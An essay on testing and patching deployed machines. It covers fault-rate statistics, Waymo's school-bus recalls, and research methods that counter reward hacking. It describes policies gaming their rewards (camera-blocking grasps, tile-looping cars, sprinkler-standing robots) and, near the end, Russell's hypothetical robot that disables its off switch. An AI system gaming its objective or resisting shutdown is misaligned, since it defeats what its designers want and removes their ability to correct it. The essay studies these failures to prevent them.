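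In other respects Go is the easier setting. The rules are exact, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and the score always identifies the winner correctly. A robot's designers must deal with cameras, friction and a reward that may leave out something important. Robots may also meet people who adapt to them, as drivers might to the traffic-smoothing cars, and those people would be more like the attacker.

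Testing with new attackers is the part of the method that carries over to robots. The patched KataGo looked perfect against the original attacker. Checking that the patched reward gives low scores to recordings of an old shortcut is a similarly limited test. Training several new policies from different starting points is a stronger test, particularly if some have larger networks or more training time than the policy that will run on the robot.

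## What can testing and patching in service show about faults nobody has listed?

Engineers can test a patched reward in only a limited number of training runs, but machines in service build up a much longer record. From that record, engineers can calculate an upper limit on how often an unlisted fault could be occurring and estimate the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind. Both calculations assume that the machine and its surroundings stay the same, but a patch changes the machine.

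### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 per cent standard, engineers rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

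p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 2.5 per cent limit for a robot that completes 120 attempts without a particular fault.

The same rule applies to miles driven. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US car safety regulator, NHTSA. If a fault had never occurred in 100 million miles, the upper limit on its rate would be three per 100 million miles, or one every 33 million. The fleet covers that distance in about 17 weeks, so the fault could still occur up to about three times a year. Lowering the limit to one per billion miles would take three billion miles without the fault, or about 29 years at that pace.

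If one failure does occur, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

Miles driven are a poor measure of testing for a fault that appears only in particular circumstances. A car can mishandle a stopped school bus only when it meets one. If it meets one every 1,000 miles, 100 million miles contain 100,000 chances to fail, but miles driven during the school summer holidays add almost none.

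The rule covers unlisted faults as well as listed ones, if someone would notice the failure. If monitoring catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it never catches a certain kind, a clean record puts no limit on how often that kind occurs. This matters for shortcuts because a grasp that only looks successful on camera is logged as a success.

### The chance that the next fault is new

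Most fleets do have faults on record, and the pattern of repeats contains information about what is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next fault is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all faults seen)

Here is an invented log of 40 faults from a fleet of delivery robots:

| Kind of fault | Times seen |
|---|---|
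| Stopped for no reason | 14 |
| Blocked a driveway | 9 |
| Waited too far into a crossing | 6 |
| Misread a temporary sign | 3 |
| Turned back at a kerb | 2 |
| Six other kinds | 1 each |

The estimate is 15 per cent, because six of the 40 faults in the log are the only ones of their kind. A fault picked at random from the log therefore has a 6/40 chance of being one that the other 39 would not have prepared the engineers for.

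If the robots have a fault every 10,000 miles, a new kind of fault should appear about every 67,000 miles. Suppose a patch completely cures the unexplained stops. Without those stops, the log would have had 26 faults, and the estimated share of faults that are of a new kind would rise to 6/26, or 23 per cent. New kinds would appear no more often than before, but they would make up a larger share of the remaining faults.

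The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of fault are still unseen or how dangerous they are. A 15 per cent chance could come from one fairly common kind or from a thousand rare ones. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the log. If they decide that the six single faults are two kinds with three examples each, no kind has appeared only once and the estimate falls to zero.

### Why patches weaken the old record

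Both formulas assume that future trials happen under the same conditions as past ones. A new city, the start of the school year or new software breaks that assumption. If a company replaces its software every four weeks, a fleet that drives two million miles a week collects eight million miles on each version. A clean record on one version can then only rule out a fault that occurs more often than about once every 2.7 million miles, a much weaker limit than once every 33 million.

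Engineers may reasonably argue that some of the miles driven before a patch still count as evidence, because most of the software is the same. How many count is a matter of judgement, since a change in one component can change how another behaves. The argument is harder to make after retraining a neural network, which can change all of its weights at once.

Cars in a fleet aren't fully independent either. They run the same software, so if one car makes a mistake on a street, the next will probably make it too. A thousand trips down the same street therefore provide less evidence than a thousand trips down different ones.

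### Searching for failures

Waiting for rare faults is slow, so engineers also search for them. An adversarial search changes the test conditions to make the machine fail, using the result of each run to choose the next. Huck and colleagues did this when they trained a simulated worker to walk into a factory robot.

A search guided by the car's safety margin can find a crash in far fewer runs than random testing. Suppose a car crashes in simulation only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, a wet road and a cyclist behind a van, and each appears independently in one random run out of 100. Random testing would need about a million runs to produce the crash. If the safety margin shrinks a little with each condition, a search can find one condition after about 100 runs, keep it, look for the next, and reach the crash after about 300. But if the car drives normally until all three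 are present, the search can't detect that it is getting closer and does no better than random testing.

A search can show that a fault exists, but the number of failures it finds does not show how often they happen. In this example, the three conditions coincide once in a million real situations, however quickly the search found them. If half the simulated runs with all three conditions end in a crash, the expected rate on the road is one crash in two million situations. This calculation depends on knowing how common each condition is and on the simulator modelling the crash accurately.

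A search that finds no faults is weaker evidence still, because a better search might find some, as happened with the patched Go program. A search also needs a definition of failure. If that definition covers only collisions, the search will miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Car makers have a standard for such faults, ISO 21448 (*Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022). It covers hazards that arise when no part has broken but the design is inadequate for a situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

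When engineers know a scenario is hazardous, they change the design or restrict where the car may drive, then test it again. Unknown hazardous scenarios have no test of their own, so engineers look for them with random simulations, long road trials and deliberate searches, and add any they find to the known ones.

The standard requires a company to set an acceptable level of risk, argue from its tests that the remaining risk is below that level, and keep monitoring the system after release. The company does not have to prove that it has found every fault. The rule of three is one way to convert such a risk target into a test distance. To show that an event happens less than once in 10 million miles, a company needs 30 million miles without the event, all driven on software versions that it can argue are equivalent.

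### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example of an unlisted fault that appeared in service and that the company then patched. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody inside to take control stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Given how far the fleet drives, the agency thought similar incidents had very probably happened before.

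Waymo explained the cause in its filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

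The 100 million miles that Waymo had driven by July could not have exposed the fault, because it appeared only when the new predictions interacted with the old features.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fix stops cars from prioritising getting out of the way over staying still for the bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

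Waymo says a wrong prediction triggered a feature meant for other situations. Neither its report to NHTSA nor the federal investigators' published accounts mention a reward function or any other optimised objective, so there is no evidence that this was a shortcut in which a reward for keeping traffic moving outweighed the law. The case is therefore evidence about patching machines in service, but not about shortcuts.

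### Violations after the update

Austin's school district could check the patch because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November its lawyers wrote to Waymo that the cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five of those incidents happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

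The update took until 17 November to reach every car, so some of the five may have involved cars without it, but that can't explain later violations. The district had counted its 20th violation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. By mid-January there were 24, and the latest happened on three days in December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

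The patch had not ended the violations, but it may have made them rarer, and Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement". The district's count rose by five in the eight weeks after its letter. At the old rate, the expected rise was 12, and the chance of five or fewer was only about 2 per cent. But those weeks included Thanksgiving and Christmas. If buses ran in only five of them, the expected rise was 7.5, and the chance of five or fewer was about a quarter. The count is therefore too small to show whether Waymo was right.

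The district also helped Waymo test its software. In early December it lent seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A test of that size had little chance of exposing a rare fault. Waymo says its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If that means 2,000, then 1.5 violations a week in Austin is about one in every 1,300 encounters, and the rate is higher once violations in other cities are included. At one in 1,300, a test with 100 encounters would show no violations 93 per cent of the time.

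Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations in all, so Waymo's 24 were about one in 300. Judging that figure requires knowing what share of the traffic around the buses was Waymo cars, which neither side has published. The district's police pointed instead to repeat violations: about 98 per cent of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a violation by one suggests the others could do the same, and a patch that works should improve them all at once.

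### A car that stopped and asked

On 23 January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate car makers, opened its own investigation. Its preliminary account of the 12 January violation, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall.

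The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the company's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, as did five other vehicles.

Waymo described the November patch as a fix for cases where the software classified the car as being in the way. Such a fix would not have prevented this violation, which happened after a person gave the car a wrong answer. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the car needed a person's input.

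Earlier figures had suggested more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in its recall, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven were not among the 12. Some of those may not have led to a citation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release.

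This also makes the Good–Turing estimate difficult to use in practice. Engineers who log all these events as "passed a school bus" will see one familiar fault that resisted a patch, but if they log them by cause, the remote agent's mistake may count as a new kind of fault.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the board was investigating that incident too.

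### What "most incidents came after the fix" means

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall had solved the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

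Incidents could have become less frequent even if most of them came after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the period afterwards could cover most of a school year. If there were 18 incidents in the nine weeks before and 30 in the 30 school weeks after, more than 60 per cent would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have halved. The true rates can't be worked out from public documents because NHTSA kept the total confidential in its filing, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing.

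Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". If its cars met 2,000 school buses a week during the roughly 20 school weeks since then, they would have had 40,000 encounters. By the rule of three, the violation rate would be below one in 13,000, about a tenth of the earlier rate in Austin on the same assumption. That would be a real success, but it would have come about four months after the update that was meant to solve the problem.

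However, citations undercount violations because they depend on a bus having a camera and on the police issuing a ticket. Waymo has published no data to support its claim. It has probably changed its software since March, so the 40,000 encounters may have involved several versions.

### Fleet patches with better results

The best-documented success comes from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. NHTSA opened an inquiry in December 2022 into cars that braked hard without good reason. According to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*, the agency analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found 10 crashes, with four injuries. Cruise improved its software's perception, prediction and planning, and recalled all 1,194 of its cars in August 2024. NHTSA closed the inquiry that month, citing the recall and its own analysis, which included data from Cruise showing less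 hard braking.

A change in rate is much easier to see in thousands of events than in two dozen. But Cruise supplied the data on the improvement. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, Cruise made some of the updates while its operations were paused between October 2023 and May 2024, which left only a few months to see how they worked on the road. Cruise claimed that the risk of unexpected braking was significantly lower, but did not claim that such braking had stopped.

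Waymo has also had a partial success. Its cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an update that reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 and, according to Waymo, made these collisions much less likely. The last collision it mentions was on 11 December, while the update was still rolling out. At the earlier average of two every three months, about three more would have been expected by the time Waymo filed the report in May 2025. If there really were none, the result is fairly unlikely to be luck, since without any improvement the chance of no collisions in that period was about 5 per cent. The fleet was also growing, which makes the result a little more convincing. But the report may not have listed every later collision.

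NHTSA closed that inquiry in July 2025, citing two recalls and its analysis of the data, as reported in The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). That same month, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then crept forward and touched it at 2 miles per hour, according to a crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. So the update did not prevent all contact with barriers, though this contact was much gentler than driving into a gate.

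A regulator can close an inquiry because a fault is mild, so a closed inquiry isn't always evidence that a patch worked. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. NHTSA had counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. It noted that Tesla had sent out software updates, but according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), it also stressed that the crashes were mostly at low speed, with minor damage and no injuries.

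### Restricting the cars instead

New kinds of fault kept appearing while Waymo was patching the old ones. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, and in June it filed another recall over driving at speed through freeway construction zones. The Good–Turing formula can't be applied directly to recalls like these, because each one groups many events together. They do show that fixing the faults involving gates and chains did little to prevent the one involving floods.

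Waymo responded differently to the flood than to the school buses. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mile per hour limit and drove into the water at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

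Austin had made a similar request in November 2025, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. It still believed its software fixes were sufficient when it announced the recall in December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop operating or continue once there is proof that its cars are breaking the law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

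Staying off the road for eight hours a day would have lost Waymo a good deal of business, including trips that may have been safer in its cars than in others. But the restriction would have worked without anyone needing to know whether a car was misjudging its position, misreading the lights or receiving a wrong answer from Michigan.

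## Can a fix cover shortcuts its designer never imagined?

Keeping a car off roads that flood works even if nobody knows why the car misjudges water. Most changes to a reward, by contrast, penalise a particular behaviour, so the designer must have seen it or thought of it first. There is a general argument that such penalties always leave a way round them. Several research groups have designed fixes that don't need a list of bad behaviours.

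### The nearest behaviour still allowed

Suppose training finds the behaviour that scores best, and the designer adds a penalty meant to cover that behaviour and everything like it. The next-best behaviour may be the most similar one that doesn't trigger the penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents it as a foreseeable result of penalising bad behaviours one at a time. For example, a machine built to make people happy might give them heroin. If the designer forbids that, the machine may find another drug with much the same effect.

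X′ is likely to score well because whatever makes X score well usually works almost as well for X′. The traffic-smoothing car showed a mild version of this in simulation. Its designers penalised gaps beyond a set limit, and a later version of the policy kept the largest gap that avoided the penalty.

The argument depends on three conditions:

- A search chooses behaviours by their results, so it can find substitutes.
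- There are too many similar behaviours for the designer to describe them all.
- The designer has no exact test of success.

Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight is nearly the centre. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define winning exactly, so nobody has to patch a chess program's goal with a list of bad positions.

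Robots fall somewhere in between. A policy that only chooses one of three gap settings each second has 3⁶⁰ possible sequences in a minute (about 4 × 10²⁸). But most differences between those sequences don't matter, and the ones that do affect a few things engineers can measure, such as gap, speed and fuel. A robot hand with many joints and a camera can fail in many more ways, and several of those failures may look like success.

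### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could write an imperfect reward that is safe however training goes. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. In words, moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

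"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when every policy is available, including those that choose actions partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. (The abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows both cases.) This makes unhackable pairs almost useless, because a constant reward can't train anything and an identical ranking allows only harmless differences, such as doubling every reward or adding a potential-based hint.

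The proof represents each policy as a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of state and action. The point's coordinates are how often the policy reaches each combination, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that combination. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and a policy's return is higher the further it lies in that direction. If two reward functions point in different directions, and the policy has room to move on all sides, some small step raises its return under one and lowers it under the other.

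For example, a cleaning robot spends 20 minutes of each hour in the kitchen, 20 in the bedroom and 20 idle. A minute in the kitchen has a true value of 2 points and a minute in the bedroom 1, but the designer set the score at 1 for both. If the robot spends two minutes less in the kitchen and three more in the bedroom, its score rises from 40 to 41 while the true value falls from 60 to 59.

The theorem still holds if training always finds a policy within some fixed margin of the best, or one with almost no randomness, because even a small region of the policy space leaves room to vary the policy in every direction.

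The conclusion is weaker if the robot has a finite number of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, so it has eight policies.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Written reward | Policies in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone scores above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
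| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom score above kitchen alone |

In the first row, the designer has left out the kitchen, which can do no harm unless the robot may choose at random what to clean. If it may, cleaning the attic half the time scores higher than always cleaning the kitchen (0.5 against 0), although it is truly worth less (0.5 against 1).

For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some imperfect but useful proxy is unhackable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer's proxy is one of them. An engineer choosing between 20 finished policies could check the proxy on every pair, but would have to find out how good each policy really is.

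Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also very strict. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from the better one to the worse. With the coin toss allowed, a robot trained on the first row's reward would still achieve a decent result by cleaning the attic and the bedroom. They note that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that comes from the reward alone. They conclude that designers have to limit which policies are possible or control the optimisation to prevent reward hacking.

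### Treating the written reward as a clue

A robot could also be less literal about its reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, programmed a simulated robot to use the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assumed that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

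A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward from the written one. If two possible rewards would have led to the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives no evidence for one over the other, so both remain possible.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, then sends it somewhere with lava, which she never considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, but adding a heavy one wouldn't have changed the robot's behaviour on the test maps, which had no lava. The robot therefore can't infer from the reward whether she would want it to avoid lava.

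Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step loses the robot 1 point. A straight path takes six steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour takes ten. The robot considers three possible values for lava, all equally likely.

| Value of a lava cell | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −36 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| +50 | 64 | 10 |
| Average | 14 | 10 |
| Worst case | −36 | 10 |

A robot that is uncertain about the true reward still walks through the lava if it maximises the average reward across the possibilities it considers, just as it would with the literal reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the path with the best worst case.

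They tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had lava on 5 per cent of the cells. In the simpler tests, the robot's software could identify lava, and the method reliably kept the robot away from it. In the harder ones, the robot received 50 numbers describing each cell, and neither the designer nor the software had a category for lava. The method still worked about as well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. When the software first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, both the robot using inverse reward design and the one that took the reward literally did worse. The literal robot did worse because the software sometimes classified lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the sorted categories are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, which made it harder to find rewards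 that fitted the training behaviour and to work out how uncertain to be about them.

"Inverse Reward Design" also modelled a shortcut. Two sensors agreed about the terrain on the training maps but disagreed about some cells on the test maps, where one indicated the target and the other indicated grass. A robot that took the reward literally might head for those cells. A robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors confirmed.

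The caution applies to anything new, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest having it ask the designer in such cases. The method also assumes that the true reward is roughly a weighted sum of features the robot can measure.

A more serious limit for shortcuts is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward worked in training. The grasping hand learned to block the camera during training, so the method would treat that behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted. It protects against a reward that fails in a new setting, but not against one that has already failed in training without anyone noticing.

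### Choosing which situation to show the designer

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, used the same kind of uncertainty to help the designer find mistakes before release. Their software keeps a set of possible true rewards, looks for a test scene that would tell them apart, and shows the designer how the robot behaves there. The designer revises the reward, the software updates its probabilities, and the process repeats. It picks the scene with the largest

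information gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's revision

Suppose two rewards are equally likely to be right, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. On an open road, both make the car drive the same way, so the designer's response doesn't help tell them apart and the information gain is zero. With a traffic cone in the lane, one reward makes the car brake and the other makes it squeeze past, so the designer's response shows which is right and the gain is one bit.

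He and Dragan tested their method in a simplified driving simulation in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The car's reward was a weighted sum of six terms, such as progress and distance from other vehicles. They compared their method with showing the designer random scenes and with showing the most crowded ones. With a simulated designer whose true reward they knew, their method led to better driving than either alternative (p < 0.05).

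Crowded scenes were less useful than they looked, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them. The current reward led to a crash in one of the revealing scenes, a fairly empty road with two other cars.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. On scenes kept back for testing, the rewards they wrote with the method's help led the car to break the fewest of seven rules against faults such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. In some of the scenes that experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of these rules. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle. A person watching could see the problem, but an automatic search for collisions would not have flagged it.

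This is an advantage over a list of known faults, because the designer only has to recognise a bad drive, not predict it. But the software could vary only the positions of cars and cones, so it could not have revealed a shortcut that appears only when a school bus is present. He and Dragan warn that unanticipated failures can still occur if the real world is very different from the scenes available in development.

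The method is also limited by the amount of computing it needs. In each round, the software must work out how the robot would behave for every candidate reward in every candidate scene. With 1,000 rewards and 100 scenes, that is 100,000 planning problems. For a simple simulated car, the software can solve them in batches, but if each one required training a policy for an hour, a round would take more than 11 years of computing. He and Dragan left open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

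### Learning what an expert avoids

Good demonstrations contain information about shortcuts, because an expert passes up the reward that a shortcut would earn. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) used this in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to learn constraints that nobody had written down. They started with a simple reward and recordings of an expert, and assumed that the expert chose between permitted behaviours with probability proportional to exp(reward). They then looked for the constraints that made the recordings most likely.

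In the running example of the grasping hand, a true grasp earns 10 points and the camera trick earns 12. If both were allowed, the model would expect an expert to grasp properly with probability

exp(10) / (exp(10) + exp(12)) ≈ 0.12

Ten proper grasps in a row would then have a chance of less than one in a billion, compared with a chance of 1 if the camera trick is banned. A clumsy fumble is worth only 2 points, which already explains why the expert avoids it without a ban. The method therefore concentrates on behaviours, such as shortcuts, that score well but that the expert never uses.

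Nobody can list every behaviour of a more complicated robot, so a neural network estimates whether each combination of state and action is allowed. Training alternates between finding the best policy under the current estimates and comparing that policy with the expert. The network lowers its estimate for combinations that the policy uses but the expert doesn't. A further term in the training objective discourages unnecessary bans.

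In one test, a vehicle on a small simulated track earned 3 points each time it drove onto a tile with a dollar sign. It was supposed to complete laps, but without constraints it moved back and forth over a single tile and scored more points than the expert. With the learned constraints, it did as well as the expert at the intended task.

Anwar and colleagues then checked whether constraints learned from one robot worked for another. They trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, using an expert that never went more than 3 units behind the starting line. They transferred the learned limit to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-like robot that had to travel in a circle. For the point robot, they relearned the limit using only Ant's position, because the point robot had no legs. Both robots matched an expert's performance. Constraints learned by two other methods also prevented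 violations, but they banned so much that the new robots earned less reward than robots trained without constraints.

The transferred constraint was a simple boundary in space, which applies in the same way to any robot. A limit on how a hand may approach an object would be harder to transfer to a hand with a different shape. The network must also receive the relevant information, so it can't learn to ban the camera trick if its inputs don't include the hand's position relative to the camera.

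### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can penalise any large change from a policy that already works acceptably, rather than identifying bad behaviours. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Training can break that correlation, as it did when simulated cars stopped on a ramp to keep highway traffic moving fast.

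Under their definition, a reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations that a trusted policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the trusted one.

To prevent this, they subtract a penalty based on how much the new policy changes where the robot spends its time. For each combination of state and action, take the share of time that the new policy spends there, square it, and divide by the trusted policy's share. Adding these up and subtracting 1 gives a measure called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Training then maximises

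proxy return − λ√χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because χ² squares the share of time the new policy spends in a situation, it heavily penalises behaviour that is rare among human drivers. If human drivers spend 0.1 per cent of their time stopped on a ramp and a new policy spends 50 per cent there, that adds 0.5² / 0.001 = 250 to χ². A change from 10 to 20 per cent in a common situation adds only 0.4. Nobody has to specify ramps in advance, so the penalty would also apply to a shortcut that nobody had imagined.

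Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the result:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Both gains are relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of its rewards. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees improvement. If the new policy does something the trusted policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

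They tested the penalty in several of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and in a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The grid's proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The insulin task swaps the two rewards from the earlier version, so the patient's health is the true reward and the cost of insulin is the proxy. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

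| Simulated task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty commonly used in training language models compares only the probabilities of actions, not their results. In the insulin task, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, which barely changed those probabilities but could still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also takes glucose levels into account.

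These results slightly overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each entry for a penalty uses the value of λ that gave the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy. The theory suggests a value for λ, but that value depends on r, which an engineer could perhaps estimate by having people score a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour. In the epidemic task, the χ² penalty prevented harm but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

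Needing a trusted policy is a larger restriction. Spot's older controller was one, but it was far slower than the learned policy. A strict penalty for new situations would have ruled out the fast running as well as any hidden shortcut.

The penalty also does little to discourage a shortcut that the trusted policy already uses. In the drawer experiment, the simulated arm sometimes opened the wrong drawer before training, and training made this more common. Across the three recorded outcomes, χ² is only about 0.2. This may not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the arm also opened the right drawer more often. Whether the new policy is worse depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does.

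None of the papers on these four methods reports a test on a physical robot. The methods can work in simulations where researchers knew the true reward or the true constraint, but those results don't establish that they would make a factory robot safer than ordinary penalties and testing would.

### LeCun and Russell on safeguards

In 2019 Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell argued on Facebook about whether designers can rely on safeguards and later corrections. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Facebook, thought they could. Russell, who helped develop both the potential-based shaping theorem and *Inverse Reward Design*, thought this approach was unsafe for powerful machines. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

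Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 10 points and the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, ignoring the button earns 9.9 points on average and pressing it earns 10. The best policy is therefore to press it, even if the robot has no instinct for survival.

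LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a term to prevent such behaviour, and compared the omission to building a car without brakes. He is right that the repair is easy in this example, because any penalty above 0.1 points makes pressing the button a bad choice. He also said designers would need a way to add terms when they discovered bad behaviour they had not foreseen. Early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and engineers corrected both.

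The discussion included an example of a nearest unblocked strategy. Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun, argued that killing people was an unlikely solution because a sufficiently powerful robot had many others, such as putting a force field around its off switch. A penalty for pressing the button would not have applied to the force field, and Russell answered that designers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

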